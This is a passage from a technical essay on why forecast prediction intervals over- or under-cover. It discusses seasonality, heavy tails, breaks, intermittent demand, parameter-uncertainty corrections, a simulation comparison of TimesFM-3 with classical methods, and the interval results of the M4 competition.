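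Leaving out seasonality tends to make intervals too wide, as R-bloggers also notes, because the seasonal swing ends up in the error. If sales follow a smooth yearly wave that rises 42 boxes above the mean and falls 42 below it, with noise that has a standard deviation of 20, the errors of a constant forecast have a standard deviation of 36. The 95% interval is then 80% too wide and covers about 97% of outcomes over the year. But at the peak and trough, the months that matter most to the planner, it covers only 92%, less than the intended 95%.

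### Changing variance, heavy tails and skew

When variance changes over time, an interval of constant width contains the actual value too often in calm periods and not often enough in turbulent ones. In GARCH models, which are common in finance, the variance rises after large errors and then returns gradually to its long-run level. Chatfield notes that, for such models, an interval based on current conditions can differ substantially from one based on average conditions.

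The difference shrinks as the horizon lengthens. Suppose the variance of next month's error is four times its long-run average, and a tenth of the excess disappears each month. A 95% interval based on the average variance then covers next month's value with a probability of only 67%. Twelve months ahead, the expected variance is only 1.9 times the average, and coverage is roughly 84%. In a calm period, the same interval would cover too often, and this over-coverage would also fade with the horizon. The present state of the series therefore matters most for short-term forecasts, and misjudging persistence does the most damage in long-term ones.

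Heavy tails mean that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Their effect on coverage depends on the nominal level. If errors follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, normal intervals with the correct standard deviation cover 84% of outcomes at the 80% level, about 95% at the 95% level, and 98% at the 99% level. Chatfield recommends 90% or perhaps 80% intervals partly to avoid problems in the tails, although in this example the 80% interval is wider than it needs to be.

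Skewed errors can produce almost the right total coverage with all the misses on one side. If errors follow an exponential distribution shifted to have a mean of zero, a symmetric 95% interval covers 94.8% of outcomes. The other 5.2% all fall above the upper bound, about twice the intended 2.5%. Chatfield notes that right-skewed errors are typical of annual economic series that cannot be negative and grow steadily. Modelling the logarithm of such a series often makes the errors more symmetric.

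### Breaks

A break is a lasting change in a series, such as a jump in its level. Its effect on coverage depends heavily on when it happens. In the next example, sales have noise of 20 boxes and the level jumps by 60. The planner ignores the break and uses the mean and standard deviation of all 100 past months.

| Time of the jump | Distance to either bound | Centre too low by | Coverage next month |
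|---|---|---|---|
| 50 months ago | 71 | 30 | 98% |
| 10 months ago | 53 | 54 | 47% |
| Just after the forecast | 39 | 60 | 15% |

An old break inflates the estimated standard deviation so much that the interval over-covers, even though its centre is in the wrong place. A recent break has hardly changed the estimated mean or standard deviation, and the upper bound is just below the new level. If the break comes after the forecast is made, the past data contain no sign of it.

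Exponential smoothing would handle the two past breaks better, because it moves its forecast towards the new level. However, a large jump suggests that shocks are permanent, so it tends to raise the estimate of α and widen the intervals at long horizons. If such jumps recur, this extra width is useful. *A simple example*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, similarly argues for keeping older data, because a history with several level shifts allows prediction intervals to reflect the chance of another.

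Chatfield thinks no method is likely to forecast well through sudden structural changes, such as those in many economic series after the 1973 oil crisis.

### Zeros

Suppose a spare part has no sales on 70% of days. Any interval that contains zero then covers at least 70% of outcomes. A central 50% interval runs from the 25% quantile, which is zero, to the 75% quantile, so it covers at least 75% of outcomes. If 80% of days have no sales, both quantiles are zero, and the 50% interval has zero width but covers 80% of outcomes.

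Over-coverage persists at higher nominal levels because no outcome can fall below zero, so a central 95% interval whose lower bound is zero covers at least 97.5% of outcomes. As with other counts, this over-coverage is not a fault in the forecast.

A normal approximation can also fail more seriously. If the shop sells five units on 30% of days and none on the rest, mean sales are 1.5 and the standard deviation is 2.3. The normal 80% interval runs from −1.4 to 4.4, so it covers the 70% of days without sales but misses every day with sales. The 95% interval runs from −3.0 to 6.0 and covers all days.

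The problem can grow with the horizon as a symmetric interval extends further below zero. *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, which compares models on the weekly sales of more than 300 items of costume jewellery, finds the normal approximation adequate one step ahead but increasingly problematic at longer horizons. For count series, *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (2025) estimates the probability of particular values, such as zero, and gives a confidence interval for that probability. For the shop, the probability of making at least one sale tomorrow may be more useful than a range that nearly always starts at zero.

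### Correcting for estimated parameters

Forecasters had developed several ways to correct prediction intervals before the recent interest in conformal prediction, which also sets bounds from past errors. Some of these earlier methods account only for error in the estimated parameters.

Analytic corrections add a term to the forecast variance. For one parameter, the term is the variance of its estimate multiplied by the square of the forecast's sensitivity to that parameter. In the random walk with drift, the estimated drift has variance σ²/n. An error in the drift is multiplied by h in the forecast h steps ahead, so the added term is the h²σ²/n above.

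Most models have no exact formula, so *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler, 1997) treats future values as approximately linear in the parameters. *More accurate prediction intervals for exponential smoothing with covariates* (Pievatolo, 2015) reports that a similar approach brought coverage close to nominal in simulations based on electricity and sales data. The approximation is awkward when an estimate reaches the edge of its permitted range. *Business Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (Snyder and Grose, 1996) treats a smoothing parameter estimated at zero as known, and acknowledges that this understates the risk.

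Bootstrapping can include parameter uncertainty if the forecaster re-estimates the model in each repetition. In Snyder and Grose's version, each repetition simulates a new past and future from the fitted model, with random errors drawn from the original residuals or a normal distribution. The forecaster estimates the parameters from the simulated past, forecasts the simulated future and records the forecast errors. After 1,000 repetitions, the quantiles of the forecast errors at each horizon give the interval for that horizon.

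The original residuals tend to be too small, so *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (2023) uses predictive residuals, which are the errors in predicting each observation from a model fitted without it. This typically improves coverage in small samples and makes no difference in very large ones.

Persistent series need a further correction. If the fitted φ is 0.8 and the true value is 0.95, every simulated series returns to its mean too quickly, so the bootstrap reproduces the error in the estimate. *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series* (2020) cites several methods that correct the bias in the estimates, and one by Clements and Kim designed for highly persistent series.

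For GARCH models, re-estimating the parameters to account for their uncertainty may not be worthwhile. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) cites evidence that coverage is similar with and without parameter uncertainty, and omits this step to save computing time.

Bayesian simulation draws the parameters from a distribution of plausible values. Snyder and colleagues first draw an error variance, then draw smoothing parameters around their estimates, replacing negative values with zero. They simulate future values with each set of parameters. They then discard the simulated values furthest from the point forecast until the required share remains. In 1997 this took less than a minute per series on a Pentium computer.

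All these methods assume that the model is right. Lee and Scholtes point out that if the model is wrong, bootstrap intervals can have the wrong coverage even with unlimited data. A Bayesian forecaster can average over several models, as Draper did for oil prices, but the average includes only models that somebody has thought of.

### Wider bounds and past forecast errors

Intervals based on Chebyshev's inequality don't require a particular error distribution. At most 1/k² of any distribution with a finite variance lies k or more standard deviations from its mean. For 95% coverage, k is √20, or about 4.47, which makes the interval 2.28 times as wide as one that assumes normal errors. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, combined this multiplier with a separate standard deviation for each horizon, calculated from the fitted errors.

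If errors were normal with the estimated standard deviation, these Chebyshev intervals would cover more than 99.99% of outcomes. In practice, their coverage can be reasonable because the extra width compensates for fitted errors understating future ones, which Gardner gives as the main reason the method works. With normal errors, the true standard deviation could be 2.28 times the estimate before coverage fell below 95%. In one quarterly series whose trend changed sharply after the forecast, the Chebyshev interval contained all eight later observations and the normal interval only three. But the multiplier is the same for every series, so the intervals are too wide where the model is good and may be too narrow where it is poor. Gardner found the method unreliable with fewer than 20 observations.

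Empirical intervals use a model's errors on data not used to fit it, as in Williams and Goodman's work on telephone lines. If a forecast is usually ten units too low, the errors centre on ten and the interval moves up. Lee and Scholtes worked out when these intervals are valid. They fit the model to a moving window of fixed length instead of adding each new observation to the fitting data.

Coverage converges to the nominal level as the series gets longer, for any point-forecasting method, provided that the series' statistical behaviour does not change over time (stationarity) and that a long enough history reveals this behaviour. The forecaster should therefore remove trends and seasonality first. The training window must stay the same length because a growing one would mix large errors from poorly estimated early models with smaller errors from later ones.

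The method needs a lot of data. With 48 months of data, a 24-month window and a 12-month horizon, it yields only 13 forecast errors. The widest possible interval runs from the smallest error to the largest, and even if the errors were independent, it would cover a new error only 86% of the time (12 out of 14). Errors from overlapping forecasts are not independent. Lee and Scholtes generally recommend at least 120 observations for horizons of up to ten steps.

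Their guarantee is also for average coverage. The quantiles come from errors pooled across calm and volatile periods, so the interval does not automatically widen when the series becomes volatile.

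## Experiments on simulated series with known properties

If 95% intervals for a company's sales cover only 85% of outcomes, the cause is hard to identify. The history may have been too short, or the market may have changed. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the process that generates the series and can vary one property while holding the rest fixed. The researcher can also work out the correct interval, which nobody can do for real sales. But the results apply only to the chosen processes.

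Simulation also avoids the risk of testing a pretrained forecasting model on public data that it was trained on. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a review of 401 datasets for evaluating 22 such models, which found that only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. The paper therefore uses its own simulated series to test the pretrained model TimesFM-3.

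### TimesFM-3 and classical methods on nine processes

Google Research released TimesFM-3, a neural network with 330 million parameters, on August 31, 2026. Jain and Sen (2026) reported in the announcement, *TimesFM-3*, that the model significantly outperformed other forecasting models on major benchmarks. For each future step it outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so its widest central interval has a nominal coverage of 80%. All the coverage figures from this study are for 80% intervals, and good coverage at 80% does not guarantee good coverage at 95%.

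Ebrahim and colleagues generated series from nine processes at lengths of 24, 48, 96 and 200 observations, with 200 series for each of the 36 combinations, or 7,200 in total. They forecast each series 12 steps ahead with TimesFM-3, seasonal naive, Theta, and two procedures that select a model automatically, AutoETS and AutoARIMA. They also averaged the quantiles from Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA to form a combined forecast. The classical methods received the true seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values. But TimesFM-3's training data included synthetic series, some of which may have come from similar processes.

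The researchers fixed the processes, lengths, measures and five predictions in a written protocol before they made any forecasts. They kept the protocol in their own archive, so the evidence for its date is a file timestamp. One prediction was that intervals from both TimesFM-3 and the classical methods would under-cover. This was wrong for TimesFM-3, whose pooled coverage over the nine processes was between 80.2% and 83.4% at every length. The classical intervals under-covered at 24 observations, but their coverage was at least 80% from 96 observations onward.

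Errors can cancel in these pooled figures, so the table gives the average of the absolute coverage differences (ACD) in the 36 separate scenarios.

| Method | Average ACD, percentage points |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 4.7 |
| AutoARIMA | 6.6 |
| Combination | 8.9 |
| AutoETS | 10.1 |
| Theta | 12.7 |
| Seasonal naive | 14.4 |

With 200 series per scenario, even perfect intervals would have an average ACD of roughly one or two points by chance. TimesFM-3 came closest to this, but its coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%.

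### Coverage by type of series

The next table shows coverage averaged over the four lengths. The last two columns give the interval score for 80% intervals, scaled as in the MSIS; lower is better. The standard error of the coverage figures is at most 1.7 percentage points.

| Process | Coverage: TimesFM-3 | Coverage: AutoARIMA | Coverage: AutoETS | Score: TimesFM-3 | Score: AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
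| First-order autoregression, φ = 0.7 | 81.7% | 77.7% | 85.2% | 6.05 | 6.36 |
| Autoregression that also uses the last error | 81.7% | 76.6% | 87.4% | 6.86 | 6.98 |
| ARIMA with persistent changes and drift | 70.4% | 70.6% | 61.8% | 21.24 | 22.03 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 5.69 | 5.65 |
| ETS with trend and season | 81.8% | 72.4% | 68.6% | 3.98 | 4.29 |
| Level with one large break | 85.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 4.55 | 7.53 |
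| Growth that levels off | 84.5% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 4.55 | 5.17 |
| Intermittent demand | 81.8% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 3.54 | 4.40 |
| Autoregression with changing variance | 80.7% | 76.0% | 82.5% | 5.67 | 5.82 |

AutoARIMA under-covered on six of the nine processes, although its overall coverage of 79.4% was close to the nominal level. Without the series that contain a break, its average coverage falls to 77.0%. TimesFM-3 had the best interval score of the six methods on seven processes, but its lead over AutoARIMA on the two simplest autoregressions was only 5% and 2%.

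Coverage was lowest on the ARIMA process with drift. Ebrahim and colleagues do not name the scenario in which TimesFM-3 covered 58.3% of outcomes, but it almost certainly belongs to this process, the only one on which the model's average coverage was below 80%. Month-to-month changes in these series are persistent, so an unexpected change of one unit eventually moves the series by 2.6 units. A naive interval, which treats the changes as independent, would cover about 52% of outcomes at step 12. AutoARIMA did no better than TimesFM-3 on this process, even though an ARIMA model generated the data.

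In the series with a break, the level jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. The classical methods covered between 96.6% and 99.9% of outcomes, with scaled widths of 4.8 to 10.4. TimesFM-3 covered between 82.8% and 88.9%, with intervals about half as wide (3.0 to 5.1), and had the best interval score at every length. The wider classical intervals are consistent with the theory that an old break inflates the estimated variance. However, each series jumps only once, so there is no later jump for the extra width to cover.

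On the seasonal series, much of the difficulty came from short histories. With 24 monthly observations, AutoARIMA selected a model without seasonality for all 400 series, and AutoETS did so for 383. On the seasonal ARIMA process, where the seasonal pattern shifts from year to year, repeating last year's values gave the best interval score of any method (4.58), while Theta, which assumes a fixed pattern, scored 16.77. AutoETS's low coverage on this process may be partly a software problem, because at 96 observations its point forecasts had more than twice the error of those from another implementation of the same procedure.

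The intermittent series have no demand in 70% of periods. In the rest, demand is one unit plus a Poisson count with a mean of 4. The correct 10% and 90% quantiles are therefore 0 and 6 units, and an interval with these bounds covers 94% of outcomes. So although TimesFM-3's coverage of 81.8% is close to the nominal 80%, it is not evidence that the model's quantiles are right.

The pinball loss is more informative for these series. TimesFM-3 had a loss about 15% lower than that of the classical methods, whose intervals are based on a normal distribution and extend below zero. But the quantiles of each series' own past values did slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length, and so did iETS, a form of exponential smoothing for intermittent series. Demand in this process is independent from one period to the next, which favours the historical quantiles. They might do worse on a product whose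 sales are declining.

Ebrahim and colleagues predicted in their protocol that classical intervals would under-cover on the series with changing variance. AutoARIMA's intervals did, with 76.0% coverage, but their coverage was almost as low on the two similar processes with constant variance, so changing variance explains little of the shortfall. Because the researchers pooled calm and volatile periods, we cannot tell from their figures whether any method widened its intervals at the right times.

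They later generated the nine processes again and forecast 48 steps ahead. TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over steps 25 to 48, and AutoARIMA's fell from 76.0% to 72.0%. AutoETS stayed at about 78%. One of TimesFM-3's worst failures at this horizon was on a growth curve that had already levelled off near 200, where its average forecast dropped to 128 by step 48.

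### Selecting the orders of an ARIMA model

The orders of an ARIMA model are the number of past values it uses, the number of past errors it uses, and the number of times it differences the series. AutoARIMA has to select these orders from the data, which helps explain why its intervals can under-cover even when the series comes from an ARIMA process.

*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) isolates this effect by simulating 10,000 series of 100 observations from a single ARIMA process, fitting models to the first 90 observations and forecasting the last ten. When the software was given the correct orders and only had to estimate the coefficients, coverage was just below the nominal 80% and 95%. When it also had to select the orders, coverage was clearly lower, and the gap grew with the horizon. The author suspects that the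 main cause is differencing the wrong number of times, which would fit the theory.

Ebrahim and colleagues found that selecting the orders also made point forecasts less accurate. With 24 observations, AutoARIMA's error on the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes was 10% to 14% higher than that of a model with the correct orders.

An ordinary bootstrap that keeps the selected orders fixed does not solve this problem. Alonso, Peña and Romo (2004), in *Introducing Model Uncertainty in Time Series Bootstrap*, proposed repeating the selection as part of the resampling. Lu and Wang (2020), in *Bootstrap Prediction Interval for ARMA Models with Unknown Orders*, tested a version of this for one-step-ahead forecasts. Their method selects the orders again for each bootstrap series, and the final interval weights each selected model by how often it was chosen.

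With 25 observations from a simple process with normal errors, a bootstrap with one fixed choice of model orders gave nominal 95% intervals that covered 91.9% of outcomes. Repeating the choice of orders raised coverage to 98.7% but widened the interval from 4.55 to 6.51. The errors had a standard deviation of 1, so a forecaster who knew the process would need a width of 3.92. With 400 observations, coverage was 97.0% with the fixed choice and 97.8% with the repeated choice.

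These figures deserve limited weight. Lu and Wang drew the "future" values from the fitted model instead of the true process, so their coverage leaves out how coefficient errors affect the point forecast. One block of their results also appears twice, with identical numbers, under two different processes and lengths. Their study supports the idea that allowing for several possible orders widens intervals, but it does not establish how much coverage this restores.

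### Estimated parameters in short seasonal series

Prediction intervals can cover too few outcomes even when the forecaster knows the right model. In a 1997 Monash University study, Snyder and colleagues compared their Bayesian simulation method with the plug-in method, which treats the estimated parameters as exact. They generated series from the additive Holt-Winters model, a form of exponential smoothing with a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, and fitted the same model to each series. They simulated ten series for each of 36 quarterly and 24 monthly scenarios and forecast up to two years ahead.

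The table gives coverage as a percentage of nominal coverage, averaged over all horizons and the 90%, 95% and 99% intervals. A value of 100 means average coverage equaled nominal coverage.

| Series | Observations | Plug-in | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 68 | 89 |
| Quarterly | 36 | 83 | 91 |
| Quarterly | 72 | 92 | 95 |
| Monthly | 36 | 76 | 96 |
| Monthly | 72 | 90 | 95 |

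Averaged over all series lengths, nominal 95% intervals from the plug-in method covered about 76% of outcomes on quarterly series and 78% on monthly ones, while those from Bayesian simulation covered about 86% and 90%. The advantage of Bayesian simulation was largest on the shortest series, where the parameter estimates are least certain. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (2001) also compared methods on quarterly retail sales from ten OECD countries and concluded that their new methods systematically improved on the existing ones.

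The number of complete seasonal cycles also seems to matter, as the theory suggests. With 36 observations, the plug-in method did better on quarterly series, which span nine years, than on monthly series, which span three. Coverage also varied widely between series. For nominal 95% intervals on quarterly series, the plug-in method averaged 80% of nominal coverage but had a median of 88%, so a minority of very poor intervals pulled the average down.

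The size of the seasonal swing made little difference to coverage. Snyder and colleagues generated half the series with no initial seasonal pattern and half with one that rose and fell by 30 units. Coverage of the plug-in intervals was 81% and 82% respectively on quarterly data, and 81% and 85% on monthly data. Quadrupling the standard deviation of the noise also had almost no effect. Both changes would greatly alter a series' strength of seasonality, so that feature would have predicted little about coverage.

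The smoothing parameters had a larger effect. On quarterly series, the plug-in result fell from 86 when the level, trend and seasonal pattern never changed to 76 when the level responded strongly to each new error. The Bayesian simulation result fell from 97 to 86. So accounting for uncertainty in the parameters helped with both kinds of series but did not remove the difference between them.

### Outliers and random parameters

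Moderate outliers had little effect in the Monash experiments. When Snyder and colleagues drew a fifth of the errors from a distribution with four times the variance, the plug-in result on quarterly series rose only from 81 to 83.

Larger outliers can matter more, and their effect depends on when they occur. In simulations from *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series*, isolated outliers in the past data widened standard bootstrap intervals so much that coverage was generally 98% or more. When the outliers occurred in the future values instead, the intervals under-covered. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the number of past outliers whether the intervals will be too wide or too narrow without also knowing whether outliers will continue.

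Ebrahim and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the fixed parameters. They drew new parameters for every series, with autoregressive coefficients up to 0.95, breaks of 3 to 15 times the noise standard deviation, and 40% to 90% zeros. In further versions, they used heavy-tailed errors, added outliers to about 3% of past observations, or did both.

For these checks they report only the accuracy of point forecasts. In the original experiment, TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario. With random parameters, heavy tails or outliers, this maximum rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while every classical method had a maximum above 2. We do not know whether the coverage results would hold under the same changes. This is a serious gap for persistent series, because the autoregressive coefficients in the original experiment were no higher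 than 0.7, and theory predicts larger losses of coverage as the coefficients approach 1.

### How closely simulated series resemble real ones

Ebrahim and colleagues also compared their simulated series with 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition on four features: spectral entropy, strength of trend, strength of seasonality, and the first autocorrelation of the changes. They counted an M4 series as represented if a simulated series was about as close to it as M4 series usually are to their nearest neighbours.

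By this measure, the fixed-parameter series represented 48.5% of the M4 series, and the random-parameter series 75.8%. The M4 series typically had stronger trends than the simulated ones, with a median strength of 0.87 compared with 0.63. M4 included no intermittent series, so the comparison cannot show how realistic the simulated demand was.

Results from simulated series did not carry over to real series with similar features. For each M4 series, the researchers used the ten most similar simulated series to predict TimesFM-3's accuracy relative to AutoARIMA. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual results and were no better than predicting the same value for every series. This test used point forecasts, and intervals might behave differently. Still, a planner should not assume that a real series will have the same coverage as simulated series with similar values of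 these four features.

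## Coverage on real series, from the first M competition to M4

Researchers measure coverage on real series by holding back the latest observations, forecasting them from the earlier ones and counting how many fall inside the intervals. Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, public forecasting contests named after their organiser, Spyros Makridakis. The first used 1,001 series and compared only point forecasts.

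Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) checked the intervals on those 1,001 series in *Confidence Intervals*. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share on the data used to fit the models, but much higher on later data for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. Lusk and Belhadjali, who also worked on that study, had found in 1986 that nominal 95% intervals from ARMA models (ARIMA models without differencing) contained only about 80% of later observations in 111 of the series.

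The good result on the fitted data is weak evidence for the models. If a planner calculates the standard deviation of a model's past errors, near 95% of those same errors will usually lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, even for a poor model. Makridakis and colleagues published tables to help forecasters build more realistic intervals.

ETS models had the same problem. When Hyndman and colleagues introduced their version in 2002, they measured its coverage on held-out data. Hyndman later recalled in his blog post on narrow intervals that the nominal 95% intervals covered between 71% and 87% of outcomes. If the errors were normal and the forecasts unbiased, intervals with 87% coverage would have needed to be 29% wider to reach 95% coverage, and those with 71% coverage would have needed to be 85% wider.

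### The rules of M4

The fourth competition, M4, was the first to score intervals as well as point forecasts. It ran from January 1 to May 31, 2018, according to MOFC. Entrants received 100,000 series without names or dates, and the organisers withheld the final observations of each. Castle and colleagues list the series by frequency.

| Frequency | Series | Past observations | Steps to forecast |
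|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 13–835 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 16–866 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 42–2,794 | 18 |
| Weekly | 359 | 80–2,597 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 93–9,919 | 14 |
| Hourly | 414 | 700–960 | 48 |

Intervals were optional in M4. *M4 methods*, the description of the competition's public code repository, counts 49 valid sets of point forecasts but only 20 of intervals, while the organisers' first results paper counted 18 of intervals. R-bloggers' *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017) announced a prize for the best intervals and a single nominal level of 95%. Because the ranking used MSIS and not the ACD, an entry with poor coverage could still win.

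Small departures from the true quantiles raise the expected score only slightly, despite the penalty of 40 points for each unit by which an observation falls outside the interval. The table shows the expected score, before scaling, of a forecaster who knows that the errors are normal with standard deviation σ but aims at a different coverage.

| Coverage aimed at | Distance to either bound | Expected score | Worse than the best by |
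|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28σ | 6.35σ | 36% |
| 90% | 1.64σ | 4.96σ | 6% |
| 95% | 1.96σ | 4.68σ | – |
| 99% | 2.58σ | 5.28σ | 13% |

But the factor of 40 lets a few series with large misses strongly affect the average. Suppose an entry scores 12 on each of 100 series. If a break in one series then puts its outcomes an average of 10 units outside the interval, where a unit is the typical past change, that series gains 400 points and the average rises from 12 to 16. The gap between first and sixth place in M4 was less than 4 points. Entrants therefore had good reason to avoid wild forecasts and allow for breaks, even if this made most of their intervals somewhat wider.

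### How the leading entries made their intervals

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes the winner, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Exponential smoothing first estimates a level and, where needed, seasonal factors for each series. The program divides recent values by these estimates and takes logarithms, which puts all the series on a similar scale. A network trained on many series at once then turns the scaled values into a lower and an upper bound for every step of the forecast. Finally, the program puts the level and seasonal factors back.

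Smyl trained the network to minimise the interval score without the scaling, because the inputs were already on a common scale. By the identity derived earlier, this is the same as minimising the sum of the pinball losses for the two bounds. The network can also learn from other series what it cannot learn from a short one. For example, thirteen yearly observations contain almost no information about how often such series break, but the network can learn much about this from thousands of yearly series together.

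The only description of each series that the network received was its field, such as finance or industry. It did not receive features such as strength of seasonality or variability. Smyl thought such features were generally worth including, but many series were too short for the long input windows these features would need, and it was hard to find features that worked for series of any length. Smyl learned of the *tsfeatures* package only after the competition.

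Montero-Manso and colleagues came second. They used features to weight several methods for their point forecasts, but their intervals gave equal weight to the bounds from the naive, Theta and seasonal naive methods. (Wang and colleagues later used M4 data to test intervals that do depend on features.) In the door-handle example, the distance from the forecast to each bound twelve months ahead was 136 boxes for naive, 39 for seasonal naive and 76 for exponential smoothing, whose width formula Theta shares. The average is 84, which depends less on whether errors accumulate as in a random walk.

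The third-placed entry was Card. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020), in *Card forecasts for M4*, averaged two simple forecasts, one from past growth rates and one from an autoregression. They then added the averaged forecasts to the end of the series as if they were real observations, fitted a richer autoregression to the extended series, and used its fitted values as the final forecasts. The errors of this richer autoregression set the basic width of the intervals.

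For yearly data, Doornik and colleagues found that standard intervals were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead. They replaced the usual formula for an autoregression with one in which the standard deviation h steps ahead grows faster:

σ × (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρʰ⁻¹)

Here ρ is the estimated persistence. If ρ is 0.9, the standard interval grows by a factor of 1.9 between one year ahead and six years ahead, and the Card interval grows by a factor of 4.7. Even a random-walk interval would grow only by a factor of 2.4. Doornik and colleagues then multiplied the widths by a factor for each frequency, chosen to minimise MSIS on held-back observations. The factor was 1.9 for yearly series, 1.3 for quarterly and monthly ones, and 0.7 for weekly ones.

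They did this on logarithms, so the intervals were lopsided once converted back to the original scale. For example, an interval of 0.5 on either side of log 100 becomes 61 to 165. This shape suits a series that grows by percentages and cannot fall below zero.

Doornik and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage with Card, although the contest was for 95%. In their tests on yearly data, 90% intervals had a slightly better MSIS. They discovered only after submitting that this was not true at the other frequencies.

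Two further entries combined standard models. Fiorucci and Louzada (2020), in *GROEC*, came fifth by combining Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, giving more weight to models that had predicted the series' own past better. Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020), in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, came sixth. They ran ETS, ARIMA, a version of Theta and a more flexible form of exponential smoothing, then took the median of the four lower bounds and the median of the four upper bounds. The median of four values is the average of the middle two, so one model that fails badly has little effect.

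### The results by frequency

The organisers report the results in *The M4 Competition* (2020). This table gives the MSIS (lower is better) of the five entries described above. The last column also includes the weekly, daily and hourly series.

| Entry | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid network (1st) | 23.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| Average of three methods (2nd) | 27.5 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
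| Card (3rd) | 30.2 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Weighted combination (5th) | 35.8 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 15.7 |
| Median combination (6th) | 35.9 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 16.0 |

Yearly series made up 23% of the data but accounted for 45% of the winner's total score. The weighted combination beat Card on quarterly and monthly series, which made up almost three quarters of the data, but lost third place to Card because of the yearly series.

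Part of the gap in MSIS between frequencies comes from the scaling, which can give persistent series a high score even when the intervals are perfect. The ACD does not have this problem.

| Method | ACD, yearly | ACD, monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid network | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Average of three methods | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Card | 0.037 | 0.054 |
| ETS | 0.111 | 0.016 |
| Weighted combination | 0.164 | 0.028 |
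| Median combination | 0.171 | 0.035 |

An ACD above 0.05 must mean under-coverage, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. ETS, which the organisers included for comparison, therefore covered 83.9% of outcomes on yearly series, in the upper part of the range Hyndman and colleagues had found sixteen years earlier. The median combination covered only 77.9%, although ETS was one of its four models, possibly because the median discards the widest bounds along with the narrowest. The combination took its intervals directly from the models, and Petropoulos and Svetunkov suggest that fitting the models to minimise MSIS might have improved them.

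Combining helps most when the models' errors differ. Suppose five intervals each extend 40 boxes on either side of their forecasts. Future sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20, and each forecast also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 15. A single interval covers 89% of outcomes. Averaging the five sets of bounds leaves the width unchanged, but the forecast errors partly cancel and coverage rises to 94%. If all five models omit the same risk of a break, averaging won't correct the omission.

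Card's coverage was 91.3% on yearly series and 89.6% on monthly ones, close to its own target of 90%. Its monthly ACD was more than three times that of ETS, but it still came third overall. This is plausible because, under normal errors, well-calibrated 90% intervals should score only about 6% worse than 95% ones.

After the competition, Castle and colleagues gave Card new intervals aimed at 95%. They returned to the standard formula for an autoregression, used the wider multipliers of the t distribution, and added an allowance divided by the length of the series, so a yearly series with 13 observations gets three times the allowance of one with 39. With almost the same point forecasts, the overall MSIS fell from 15.2 to 13.3, which would have placed second, though comparing intervals designed after the contest with actual entries is not quite fair. The improvement was twice the 6% that the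 change of target alone would explain if errors were normal, so the new formula probably helped too.

### Why yearly series were hardest

Short histories are probably only part of the reason for ETS's low coverage on M4's yearly series. Suppose a series is a random walk with drift, and a forecaster estimates the drift and the error variance from past changes but ignores the uncertainty in both estimates. With 13 observations, a nominal 95% interval six years ahead covers about 86% of outcomes. With 28, a length that Castle and colleagues treat as representative of M4's yearly series, it covers about 91%, and coverage is higher at shorter horizons. ETS averaged only 83.9% over all six years.

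The series were also persistent. When Castle and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each series on its previous value, the coefficients clustered near 1 at every frequency, so shocks hardly fade. The estimate often exceeded 1 in the short yearly series, which would make forecasts explode. Doornik and colleagues point out that a single explosive forecast could distort an entry's average.

Such strong persistence can also distort estimates of other features. The M4 benchmark methods tested for seasonality by checking whether values one season apart were correlated. In a persistent series, they nearly always are, with or without a seasonal pattern. When Castle and colleagues applied the test to changes in the logarithms, they found seasonality in fewer series. The difference was greatest for daily data, which they tested for a five-day pattern that the data did not have.

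Castle and colleagues fitted Card's final model to the yearly and quarterly series, divided each error by the model's standard error, and compared the more than 2.6 million results with a normal distribution. The match was good within two standard deviations. Beyond that, errors were more common than a normal distribution implies, as one would expect of economic series that occasionally break.

They also built an artificial process that resembles the yearly series. Its logarithm follows a random walk whose growth varies between series and averages about 3% a year. In about 1% of years, an extra shock of at least 5.2 times the usual standard deviation permanently shifts the series. Over six years, about 6% of series have at least one such shock. A forecaster who knew everything about the process except these extra shocks would give 95% intervals that cover about 91% of outcomes in the sixth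 year.

Castle and colleagues' new intervals had close to the right coverage on M4 but were slightly too wide on artificial series from this process. The real series may therefore be harder to predict than the artificial ones. M4 includes a few extremely large breaks that the process will not produce, and it may have more changes in variance.

These results don't cleanly separate the effects of length, persistence and breaks, because the yearly series tend to be short and persistent and to contain breaks. Monthly series are also persistent, but they usually have far more observations for estimating a model, and their forecasts extend only 18 months ahead. A planner with 15 years of monthly data should not expect the 84% coverage that ETS achieved on yearly series.

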